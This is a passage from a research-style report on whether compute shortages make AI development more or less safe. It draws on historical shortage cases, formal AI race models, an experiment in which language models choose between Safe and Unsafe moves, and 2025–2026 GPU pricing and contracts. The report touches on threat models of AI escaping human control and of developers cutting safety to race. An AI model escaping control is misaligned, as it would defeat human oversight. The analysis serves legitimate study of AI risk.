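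The pig disease gave suppliers a stronger motive to cheat, but fraud caused the harm. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes the heparin case as suspected economic adulteration, in which someone adds an ingredient to make a product look more valuable or cost less to produce. It puts the melamine found in American pet food in the same category. Melamine makes food appear richer in protein, so adding it is profitable whether or not the real ingredients are scarce. The link between the pig disease and the heparin fraud rests on timing and motive, because investigators never publicly established who added the substitute.

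Weak inspection, which predated the shortage, made the fraud easier. The FDA had never inspected the Chinese plant that supplied the contaminated heparin, and had confused it with a similarly named plant when approving it in 2004. The agency inspected no Chinese heparin firms in the 20 months before the crisis and carried out 14 inspections during and after it, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *No inspections of heparin sites in China in 20 months pre-crisis* (2010). Only two of the 11 firms it visited had been inspected before.

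Scarcity also did harm in a way unrelated to fraud, by delaying a recall. Baxter, which sold the contaminated heparin, supplied about half of the American market. In early February 2008 it stopped making the suspect vials, but the FDA let hospitals keep using those they had because it feared that a sudden recall would leave patients without an essential drug. Baxter recalled nearly all of its remaining heparin only at the end of the month, after the FDA was satisfied that a competitor could supply enough.

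American regulators then required tests that could distinguish heparin from the substitute. GAO's *Response to Heparin Contamination Helped Protect Public Health* (2010) dates the crisis to January through May 2008 and concludes that the FDA's response worked.

### Liberty ships, 1941–1946

In 1940, German attacks were sinking British merchant ships faster than British yards could replace them. In January 1941 the United States announced a programme to build a simple cargo vessel, soon known as the Liberty ship, and American yards eventually built 2,710 of them. The first took about eight months to build, but by 1943 the average was around six weeks. Experienced shipbuilders were scarce, so the yards hired tens of thousands of people who had never built a ship and taught them to weld, which was quicker to learn and to do than riveting.

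A board of inquiry set up by the US Navy Secretary reported in 1946 on 4,694 welded merchant ships, including Liberty ships. It found that 970, about a fifth, had suffered fractures. Eight ships were lost and 26 people died.

The board blamed the cracks mostly on the steel and the ships' design, rather than on new welders working at great speed. The steel turned brittle in cold water, and the specifications of the time did not screen out such steel. The metallurgist Constance Tipper, working in Cambridge, showed how strongly the steel's behaviour depended on temperature. The design had sharp corners, especially at the cargo hatches, where stress concentrated and cracks could start. Experienced welders would not have removed either fault. Bad welds did give cracks further places to start. In a riveted hull, a crack usually stops at the edge of a plate, but a welded hull is in effect one piece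 of metal, so a crack could run right round the ship.

Haste probably did some damage. Peter Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, linked production records to later fractures and found that a small part of the yards' productivity gains came from lower quality. The programme's speed may have had a larger effect that comparisons between ships can't detect. If the yards had first built ten ships and sent them through a North Atlantic winter, they might have discovered the flaw before repeating it in hundreds of hulls.

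The yards and the authorities fixed the problem during the war by rounding and reinforcing the hatch corners and fitting riveted joints to stop cracks from spreading. Better steel specifications came later. Crews bore the risk in the meantime. Still, the 26 deaths were few compared with the thousands of merchant seamen killed in enemy attacks, and a slower programme that left the Allies short of ships might well have led to more deaths than it prevented.

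### Respirators, 2020

An N95 respirator is a tight-fitting mask that filters out at least 95 percent of very small test particles. Hospitals and governments ran short of them in early 2020 and bid against each other, often paying in advance for goods they hadn't seen. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal agency, normally has to approve any respirator that American health workers use. On 3 April 2020, the FDA issued an emergency authorisation for Chinese models that lacked this approval. A manufacturer could qualify with a test report from an independent laboratory.

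Many of these reports turned out to be unreliable. NIOSH tested imported respirators itself and found that a large share filtered out well under 95 percent of particles. On 7 May, the FDA stopped accepting models based on such reports and cut its list from about 80 manufacturers to 14. That September, ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, reported on tests of nearly 200 masks and estimated that 60 to 70 percent of the Chinese-standard masks imported by US hospitals did not meet the American standard.

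The mask shortage lowered a safety standard because the FDA relaxed its rules to increase supply. But the shortage doesn't necessarily explain every bad mask. Counterfeiters committed fraud by selling fakes under the names of approved manufacturers, and the FDA initially relied on paperwork that it had no time to check.

The relaxed rule also did not necessarily make health workers less safe. A well-fitting mask that filters 80 percent of particles lets through four times as many as a proper N95, but far fewer than no mask. A nurse whose only alternative was a loose surgical mask was probably better off with it. The danger was greatest for a nurse who thought she was wearing an N95 and took more risks as a result. Nobody knows how many infections resulted. The FDA ended the emergency authorisation in the summer of 2021, when approved respirators had become plentiful.

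### Did rush buying and lower safety go together?

| Case | Rush buying | Lower safety | Who bore the harm | What ended the rush or restored standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | Yes, by governments and households | No sign of it | Poor people in importing countries | News of extra supply, and an end to huge tenders |
| Network equipment | Yes, at least by Cisco | No sign of it | Shareholders and staff | A collapse in demand |
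| Computer chips | Yes, but of unknown size | One reported case | Car workers, later chipmakers | Weaker demand |
| Heparin | Not documented | Yes | Patients | Better tests, a recall and inspections |
| Liberty ships | No, the government directed production | Yes | Crews | Changes to the design, later better steel |
| Respirators | Yes | Yes, though perhaps better than the alternative | Probably health workers | Government testing, later ample supply |

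Only the respirator case clearly combined rush buying with lower safety. In the rice and Cisco cases, buyers behaved much as the purchasing models predict, and the harm was financial or came from some buyers going without. Heparin and the Liberty ships became dangerous without any known rush by buyers. Tesla's missing control units, if CNBC was right, fall in between. Six cases are too few to settle the matter, but they give little reason to treat a wave of large orders as a warning sign of unsafe products.

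In all three cases of unsafe products, the existing checks could not catch the problem. The heparin test could not distinguish the drug from the substitute, steel specifications did not cover brittleness in the cold, and the FDA accepted laboratory reports for masks without testing the masks itself. Shortage exposed these weaknesses or made them more harmful, but it created one only in the case of respirators, by leading the FDA to relax its rules.

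Standards can also recover before supply does. The FDA removed most of the Chinese mask makers from its list in May 2020, about a month after admitting them, while hospitals were still desperate for masks. Shipyards modified the Liberty ships during the war. In both cases, someone outside the factory had the evidence and authority to insist on higher standards. This complicates one test of whether a shortage caused a lapse in AI safety, which is to see whether safety practice recovers when the shortage eases. Practice may recover earlier because of an outside inspector, and the shortage may still have caused the lapse.

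These cases don't show how often shortages lead to safety lapses. If three industries began selling dangerous products during shortages, a historian who collects disasters would find those three whether 200 industries had suffered shortages or only six, but the risk would be 1.5 percent in the first case and 50 percent in the second. An estimate would need a list of shortages drawn up without regard to how they ended. Medicines would be a good place to start, since the FDA counted 251 new drug shortages in the United States in 2011, and very few drug shortages are known to have led to anything like the heparin fraud. The count would need careful handling, because many drug shortages begin when a factory fails an inspection, which means that poor quality caused the shortage rather than resulting from it.

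### What carries over to AI developers

The lessons about rush buying apply fairly directly to AI. AI developers depend on TSMC, which complained of double booking in 2021. Like Cisco, they wait a long time for deliveries, and many have committed to purchases in advance. Rice keeps for a long time and people will always eat it, but a GPU loses value as soon as a better one appears. A developer that overbuys is therefore more likely to be left with devalued stock, as Cisco was, than a household that buys too much rice.

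The heparin case is the weakest parallel to AI development. A supplier made the drug dangerous by adulterating it, whereas a developer short of GPUs trains a smaller model or waits, and neither response adds anything harmful to the model. A shortage of data is a closer parallel, because a developer might fill the gap with material of unknown quality. The delayed recall could also happen again with AI. If hospitals or banks depended on one developer's model and rival developers had no spare compute to take over the work, the developer might hesitate to withdraw the model even after finding a serious fault.

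The Liberty ships are probably the closest match to AI development on safety. The yards built a new kind of ship very quickly, and its worst flaw appeared only under conditions that nobody had tested. An AI developer can also spread an unnoticed flaw to millions of users, much faster than a shipyard could. It can usually correct or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, which is easier than refitting a ship at sea, but it cannot recall a model that the public has already downloaded.

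AI developers also have different reasons to hurry. The shipyards and the FDA took risks because delay would have led to other people's deaths. An AI developer that postpones a launch by a month mainly loses revenue and perhaps its lead, although its users also miss any benefit the model would have given them in that time. When the FDA relaxed its rules, it announced the change and could measure the result against a fixed standard of 95 percent. A developer that cuts testing from four weeks to one may not have to tell anyone, and there is no comparable numerical standard for whether a model is safe enough to release.

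## What models of an AI race predict when compute becomes dearer

In a race model, rivals compete for a prize, and each decides how much safety to give up for a better chance of winning. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early one for AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses a similar model. Each developer starts with a certain capability and is slowed down by safety precautions. A developer that cuts its precautions is more likely to win, which encourages its rivals to cut theirs.

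Researchers call the performance or speed that a developer gives up for safety the *safety tax*. Suppose a developer must give up one point of capability to be completely safe, and Alder has 5 points to Birch's 4.6. Even if Birch takes no precautions, Alder can give up almost 0.4 points for safety and still win. If a shortage halves both capabilities, the gap shrinks to 0.2 points, and the race becomes more dangerous because Alder must now give up less than 0.2 points to be sure of winning.

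But this example assumes that safety requires giving up one point no matter how capable the systems are. A model of a compute shortage has to account for the fact that weaker systems may be easier to make safe and that safety work itself needs compute.

### A race in which developers buy compute

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy compute at a set price and divide it between performance and safety. Two formulas describe what they get for it:

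performance = B × (compute spent on performance)^β

safety = A × (compute spent on safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

A and B measure how good a developer is at turning compute into safety and performance. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance grow as compute increases. If both are 0.5, a developer needs four times as much compute to double its output. The exponent θ (theta) measures how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. At θ = 1, doubling performance halves safety unless the developer uses more compute for safety.

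A high θ therefore means a high safety tax. It could be negative if customers reject unsafe products. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were capable and safe.

In the model, a developer's safety level is the odds that it doesn't cause a disaster, so a level of 9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a 90 percent chance of not causing one. In the main version, any developer can cause a disaster, so two developers at that level would have an 81 percent chance of avoiding disaster altogether. In a second version, only the winner can cause a disaster.

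Each developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. If Alder's performance is 3 and Birch's is 1, Alder wins 75 percent of the time. The prize is worth 1, nobody collects it after a disaster, and each developer tries to maximise:

(chance of winning without a disaster) − (chance of disaster × cost of disaster) − (price of compute × compute bought)

Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, a higher compute price makes disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. Their formal claim, derivation and abstract all support this condition, although one sentence in their introduction gives the opposite one.

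### Why halving compute can help or hurt

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so α/β is 1. A developer that wants to double its performance needs four times as much compute for performance. To do this without becoming less safe, it also needs eight times as much compute for safety if θ is 1.5, but only twice as much if θ is 0.5. So when θ is high, a developer that changes both budgets by the same proportion becomes less safe as it grows and safer as it shrinks.

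Multiplying both budgets by c multiplies the odds of safety by c^(α − θβ). The table shows what happens when a developer whose odds of safety are 9 loses half its compute and keeps dividing the rest in the same proportions.

| θ | Odds multiplied by | New odds | Chance of causing no disaster (90% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.59 | 5.4 | 84.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 7.6 | 88.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 90% |
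| 1.5 | 1.19 | 10.7 | 91.5% |
| 2 | 1.41 | 12.7 | 92.7% |

Halving both the safety and performance budgets has two opposing effects on safety. The smaller safety budget multiplies the odds of safety by 0.71. The smaller performance budget reduces performance to 71 percent of its old level, and the weaker system is easier to make safe. At θ = 1.5, this second effect multiplies the odds by 1.68, which more than offsets the first. At θ = 0.5, it multiplies them by only 1.19, so the developer ends up less safe.

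Developers would also change how they divide their compute, because extra safety is worth less to them when disaster is already unlikely. This softens the effect of the shortage without reversing it. Take two identical developers, each with odds of 9, whose loss from a disaster would be half the value of the prize. At θ = 1.5, the model's equations imply that each uses half its compute for safety. If the price of compute roughly doubles, each buys half as much and uses only 46 percent of it for safety, so the odds rise to 9.7, compared with 10.7 if the split had stayed the same. At θ = 0.5, the share used for safety rises from 33 to 36 percent, and the odds fall to 8.0, compared with 7.6 under an unchanged split.

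At θ = 1.5, both developers devote a smaller share of a smaller amount of compute to safety, yet disaster becomes less likely. A cut in a safety team's compute is therefore not enough to show that a shortage has made AI more dangerous, because the danger also depends on how much less capable the shortage has made the developer's systems.

The model describes a high price for compute rather than rationing, but the result is the same for identical developers. A developer weighs safety against performance in the same way whether it receives a fixed ration of compute or buys the same amount at a high price.

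### When only some developers run short

A shortage rarely raises all developers' costs equally. If one developer has a long contract at last year's price and another has to pay today's, the first in effect gets a discount. Jensen and colleagues test the effect of such discounts by holding one developer's price fixed and lowering the other's.

Unless θ is fairly low, a moderate discount makes a disaster more likely, because it improves the performance of the favoured developer, Alder, faster than it improves safety. But as the discount approaches 100 percent, the chance of disaster approaches zero. Birch can no longer compete in practice, so Alder can stop worrying about performance and use its compute for safety.

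The second result assumes that better performance benefits Alder only by raising its chance of winning a fixed prize. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't strictly hold if performance is valuable in itself. This is a serious limitation, because an AI developer with no rivals could still earn more by selling a better model.

The risk of a disaster also depends on which developer keeps its cheap compute. In one set of calculations, one developer gets twice as much performance as the other from the same compute, and one of the two pays half price. If θ is high, a disaster is less likely when the stronger developer gets the discount, because a bigger lead takes some pressure off it. If θ is very high, a disaster is least likely when neither developer gets a discount. If θ is low and any developer can cause a disaster, it is safer for the weaker developer to get the discount,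 because giving it to the stronger one would widen the gap and push the weaker one to cut corners on safety.

In the model, a shortage doesn't always do less harm when it spares the most cautious developer. Cheap compute for a cautious developer can push a reckless rival to cut safety to keep up, and the cautious developer may be unable to make up for it. If the reckless developer gets the cheap compute instead, it is under less pressure, and its cautious rival won't cut safety by as much to keep up. Favouring the cautious developer is reliably better only when just the winner can cause a disaster and the developers disagree greatly about how hard safety is to achieve.

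### What the compute model leaves out

To test these claims, Jensen and colleagues chose many combinations of parameters, had a computer adjust each developer's choices until neither wanted to change, and accepted a claim if it held in every combination. They call the claims robust observations rather than strict mathematical results, and there could still be exceptions among the combinations they didn't test.

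The model also assumes that developers choose everything at once, so a shortage cannot arrive halfway through a project. Suppose Alder has already trained its system when it loses half of its safety compute. The system's performance is now fixed, so Alder gets no benefit from having a weaker one. With α at 0.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster fall from 9 to 6.4, and the probability from 90 to 86.4 percent, whatever θ is. Alder could avoid this by taking longer over its tests, but the model doesn't include delay as an option.

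Developers also cannot enter or leave the race in these models. This omission matters because a severe shortage might bankrupt a small developer or lead it to wait. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can distort the decision to enter in either direction. Firms may deploy AI too early if the first product has an advantage. But they may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experience at no cost to themselves, so that too few enter.

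### Fewer developers, or less compute for each

A shortage can reduce the number of developers, the compute each one has, or both, and the consequences may differ. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster once somebody builds it. On this reasoning, a shortage that forced firms to merge could reduce the danger.

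Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the danger depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. Below that size, firms expect to benefit from achieving AGI. Above it, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), her and Bueno de Mesquita's public policy school, that a disaster caused by a rival would hurt a firm even if it stayed out of the race, so it may as well try to win.

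The article adds that extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms. If so, a shortage that left every firm with less would delay AGI in any market, but it would make AGI more dangerous in a market with few firms and less dangerous in one with many. The common view that less compute is safer matches the market with many firms. The actual industry may be closer to the market with few, since only a few companies build the most capable models, but nobody knows the critical number of firms at which the effect on safety reverses.

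In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan quantifies the effect of having more competitors. His scenario begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer always uses 5 percent of its compute for safety research and chooses how much of the rest to use for capability research.

| Scenario | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
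|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three under a common rule that may delay arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three under a common rule with no such limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures depend on chosen inputs and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the strength of competition until three racing developers chose to devote 50 percent to capability research. The model calculates the other rows from these values.

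The table suggests that the risk would fall from 75 to 53 percent if a shortage removed one of three developers. But the calculation leaves the other two with the same compute as before. In a real shortage, they might buy the third developer's chips and speed up.

Gan's scenario has no compute shortage, since every developer's compute doubles every six months. But if a developer uses half as much compute for capability research throughout, the period lengthens only from 18 to 22.1 months, partly because the delay gives its compute more time to grow before the later stages.

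### Common rules on speed

Under the common rule in the table, all three developers spend the same share of compute on capability research, chosen to maximise their combined payoff. All three would prefer this to racing, but each would gain by breaking the rule.

Gan explains the temptation by asking how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a developer will accept it. Under the common rule, the delay must reduce cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points, just enough to make up for receiving profits a month later. A racing developer demands a reduction of 8.3 points. Half a point of the difference arises because the developer counts only a third of the danger it creates, ignoring the part that falls on its two rivals. The other 7.5 points arise because it fears losing the prize.

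The fear of losing the prize matters less when the danger is smaller. When Gan starts with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, a racing developer demands only 1.7 points. The common rule still reduces the chance of catastrophe, to about 4 percent.

If only one of the three developers slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two reduce their spending on capability research just from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, about a quarter of the improvement that the rule would bring. A shortage that affected a single developer and spared its safety research would have much the same effect. Its rivals would slow down a little, but most of the race would continue.

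When one developer makes a small cut, its rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on how large the prize is compared with what a developer keeps if it loses. UChicago Harris reports a more hopeful result from the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which competitors slow down too if a firm convincingly commits to going slower.

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. The accord doesn't limit the speed of development, so Gan concludes that it wouldn't slow the race in his model. Even if audits led all three developers in the model to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of their compute, they would put the remaining 75 percent into capability research. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent under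 a common rule with the same safety budget. The model probably overstates how much compute developers would put into capability research, because it assumes they earn nothing from serving customers. Gan studies that use of compute in another paper.

Sharing discoveries can also slow the race. In the model, if all developers published their capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow down as much as under the common rule. Real developers publish late and keep some findings secret, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published.

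### Slowing down without a rule

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether two firms might slow down without any rule requiring it. In their model, each firm chooses at every moment how fast to advance its capability, from zero to a maximum speed. Safety advances at a steady pace below that maximum, and a disaster can happen only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

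If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, they don't both race, and keeping pace with safety can be an equilibrium. In between, either outcome is possible, because a firm will hold back only if it expects its rival to do the same. Slowing down is easier to sustain when safety advances faster and when firms care more about future profits. It is harder when firms can keep new capabilities secret for longer, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

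Whether a shortage encourages restraint again depends on how much of it falls on safety research. Suppose both firms' profits grow by 10 percent a year if they race and by 6 percent if they advance only as fast as safety research allows. Restraint is worthwhile for both only if racing carries a disaster risk of more than about 4 percent a year. If a shortage lowers the firms' top speed, so that racing brings growth of only 8 percent, but doesn't slow safety research, this break-even risk falls to 2 percent and restraint becomes more attractive. If the shortage also halves the pace of safety research, growth under restraint falls to 3 percent and the break-even risk rises to 5 percent, making restraint less attractive than before the shortage.

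Researchers disagree about whether a shared danger can stop a race. *The Suicide Region* (2025) concludes that developers will stop only if they have to bear the losses from ruin themselves, and it calculates how much private liability that would take. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the prospect of losing all future profits can be enough to deter them. But that prospect might not deter a firm that believed its own slowdown would hardly change the risk.

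### How people and language models play the race

These models assume that developers calculate their best choices, which real people may not do. Fernández Domingos and Han ran a game with pairs of people in which Unsafe development was faster than Safe development but risked a setback. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied shared them.

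Players also earned a small number of points each round. Each got 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Only players who won or tied risked a setback, in which they would lose everything. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

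These rules give players a strong incentive to choose Unsafe. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. If one of them instead chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize. Even when the maximum chance of a setback is 90 percent, a single Unsafe choice carries only a 10 percent chance, so the player can expect about 99 points. Unsurprisingly, participants often chose Unsafe even in the riskiest group.

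Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often with a 90 percent maximum than with 60 percent, but found no significant difference. Participants' willingness to take risks, measured in a separate gambling task, didn't predict their choices either. In an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions, the odds of choosing Unsafe were up to about 1.9 times as high if the other player had just done so. People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it later.

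This is some evidence that rivals match each other's cuts in safety, but weaker evidence that a shortage would start such a cycle. The closest thing to a shortage in the game is falling behind. The effect of falling behind is uncertain and hard to isolate, because choosing Unsafe itself puts players ahead. An experiment could test the effect of a shortage more directly by slowing one randomly chosen player halfway through and checking whether both players then chose Unsafe more often.

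*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which Fernández Domingos and Han also co-wrote, repeated the game with seven language models. Each model made 60 races' worth of choices under the same rules. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time, while the models' rates ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22 percent of the time and Claude Opus 5 did so 33 percent of the time.

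A model may not understand the game, so these differences don't show that one model is more cautious than another. Pham and colleagues tested how well an eighth model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the rules. It recalled them correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time. When they gave it a card showing the immediate consequences of each choice, its rate of Unsafe choices rose from 52 to 61 percent, although the game had not changed.

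The researchers also ran races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading, which fits the idea that falling behind makes competitors reckless. But after the researchers told it that it represented an executive who liked risk, it chose Unsafe 50 percent of the time when last and 63 percent when leading. Adding players didn't consistently make the models less safe. Pham and colleagues call all of this exploratory, and the language models resemble real AI developers even less than the human players did.

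### Has anyone measured the numbers that matter?

Whether an industry-wide rise in compute prices makes AI safer or more dangerous depends mainly on θ, α and β. Researchers know most about β, because many experiments have measured how an AI model's performance improves with compute. Jensen and colleagues found much less research on how safety improves with compute (α), and they give no estimate of θ. The safety studies they cite measure results on particular benchmarks rather than the chance of a disaster.

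They do mention a 2022 study by Yuntao Bai and colleagues, in which language models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improved in similar ways as they grew larger. This would fit a low θ, in which case dearer compute would reduce safety. But harmlessness in that study was about how a chatbot answers people. Gan assumes that a more capable model is better able to escape human control, which points to a high θ. Both could be right, because θ may differ from one danger to another. A shortage of compute might then leave developers with models that give more bad advice but are less able to escape control.

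Developers could measure part of this by training models of several sizes, spending the same share of compute on safety each time, and comparing how often the models fail tests for a particular danger. If the larger models failed more often, that would suggest θ is greater than α/β for that danger. The tests would miss dangers that appear only in models larger than those tested.

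## How developers competed for compute in 2025 and 2026

The race models treat a compute shortage as a higher price or a smaller share for each developer. In the shortage that began in late 2025, suppliers both raised prices and rationed capacity, and developers that had reserved capacity early fared much better than the rest.

### GPU rents in two shortages

An earlier shortage followed the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, kept GPUs for their own projects and for favoured customers such as OpenAI, according to Exame's *Startups sufocadas* (2026). Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023, according to Epoch AI, and the shortage eased in 2024 as data centres began using the new chips. By October 2025, renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost only $1.70 an hour.

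Rents then rose again. Three research firms track them, but they cover different GPUs and contracts, so prices in this table can't be compared across rows. The B200 is part of Blackwell, a newer generation of Nvidia GPUs than the H100.

| GPU and research firm | Earlier price per hour | Later price per hour | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70 in October 2025 | $2.35 in March 2026 | 38% |
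| Blackwell, short-term rental (Ornn) | $2.75 in February 2026 | $4.08 in April 2026 | 48% |
| H100 (Silicon Data) | just under $2 in January 2026 | nearly $3 in August 2026 | about 50% |
| B200 (Silicon Data) | just under $5 in January 2026 | $5.50–5.80 in August 2026 | 10–20% |

Silicon Data's figures, published in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), are surprising because GPUs normally get cheaper as they age. Customers who couldn't get new chips were settling for old ones.

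The jump in Blackwell rents that the Hindustan Times reported probably exaggerates the trend. Ornn data cited in *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) also show B200 rents falling about 23 percent below their January level during the first quarter. If $2.75 was the bottom of that dip, the January price was about $3.60, and the April price was only 14 percent higher.

The larger increases came later. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that by October, B200 rents had risen 120 percent since January and H100 rents 35 percent. The Russian article gives 111 and 54 percent from the same source, so it is more certain that rents rose than by how much.

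In November the GPU rental market split between small and large clusters. SemiAnalysis found that rents for the newest Blackwell chips fell 10 percent in a month, the first drop ever for many contracts, but said that weak demand wasn't the cause (Investing.com's *Musk: Mietpreise für große KI-Chip-Cluster steigen kräftig*). SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which now owns xAI and rents out GPUs, cut its quotes for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. The analysts New Street Research thought SpaceX was merely bringing small customers' prices closer to those of large ones (CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt*, 2026). Musk said that rents were falling for groups of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs but still rising for the large, tightly connected clusters that developers use for training. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but if he is right, the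 fall in prices helped frontier developers little.

### Demand, chips and memory

AI companies measure usage in tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes. OpenAI's API, which businesses and programmers use to connect their software to its models, processed 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 and 15 billion in late March 2026. Much of the industry's growth in usage came from agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks such as writing software and use far more tokens than a chat does.

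Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares demand for AI compute with supply. The world's newest Nvidia systems made up about 40 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that if they all ran one large open model, they could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second, depending on how much text each request contains. It puts potential demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, and estimates that demand was growing about tenfold a year while capacity was growing 3.4-fold.

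If capacity starts at 20 billion tokens a second and demand at 4 billion, demand overtakes capacity in about 18 months at those growth rates. Capacity may already have been too small for the longest requests, which agents often make.

The estimate is rough, because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind those tokens are, and a small model needs much less compute per token. Supply also grew faster than Epoch AI first thought. In November, it reported that capacity for agents' work had grown 4.6-fold in a year, which would lengthen the 18 months to about two years. The tenfold growth in demand may not have lasted, since 聯合新聞網 reported that two measures of AI spending had levelled off by December.

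Chip suppliers couldn't respond quickly. GPUs need high-bandwidth memory to get data fast enough, and its three big producers had sold most of their 2026 supply by the spring. Amazon had nearly sold out of its Trainium2 AI chips, and customers had reserved much of the capacity of a version due in 2027. According to Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*, the five largest cloud and data-centre companies had tripled their capital spending since 2024, while about 50 hardware makers had raised theirs by only half.

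Hardware makers feared being stuck with idle factories, and TSMC had already seen customers double-book chips in 2021. Its caution probably prolonged the shortage.

### How developers secured supply

Anthropic buys much of its computing capacity 12 to 18 months before using it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), so it has to predict demand. Buying too much cuts profits, and buying too little sends customers to competitors, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 because sales grew much faster than the capacity it had reserved. When it runs short, it rents extra compute for short periods at a higher price.

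Smaller developers faced stricter terms. Cloud companies often wanted up to 30 percent of a multi-year contract in advance, and sometimes a guarantor, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. Microsoft required customers who wanted Blackwell GPUs to rent at least 1,000 for a year, and it gave priority to the roughly 1,000 companies that spent the most on its cloud. It could take GPUs back if they sat idle for a few hours.

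Large advance payments and the threat of losing idle GPUs discourage hoarding, although a customer could keep its GPUs by running pointless work on them. Giving priority to big spenders has the same weakness as allocating by past sales.

Suppliers also helped their largest customers pay for compute. In April, Anthropic announced a $100 billion partnership with Amazon, and Google said it would invest $40 billion in Anthropic. Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips (TPUs), backed loans instead. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), investors committed $34.5 billion to a company created to buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. Most of the guaranteed debt carries 5.75 percent interest, while the unguaranteed debt carries 8.5 percent. The guaranteed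 lenders accept a lower rate partly because they are also repaid first.

Epoch AI concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier developers' compute. Finance is more likely to limit a start-up without a backer such as Broadcom.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public. It described many compute contracts but left the total blank. Tom's Hardware added up the contracts and got $782–807 billion.

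| Supplier | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | about $161.2 billion | five-year leases | Only after a default |
| Google | at least $114.5 billion | to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | to May 2033 | Only for a serious breach or undelivered capacity |
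| Nscale | up to $44.6 billion | into 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as missed delivery |
| Lambda | about $41.3 billion | into 2034 | Mostly if Lambda fails to secure a site or deliver |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google and others, for later TPUs | $125–150 billion (estimate) | delivery in 2028–2031 | Not disclosed |
| AMD | over $20 billion expected | from 2027 | Only for a serious breach, but no fixed sum |

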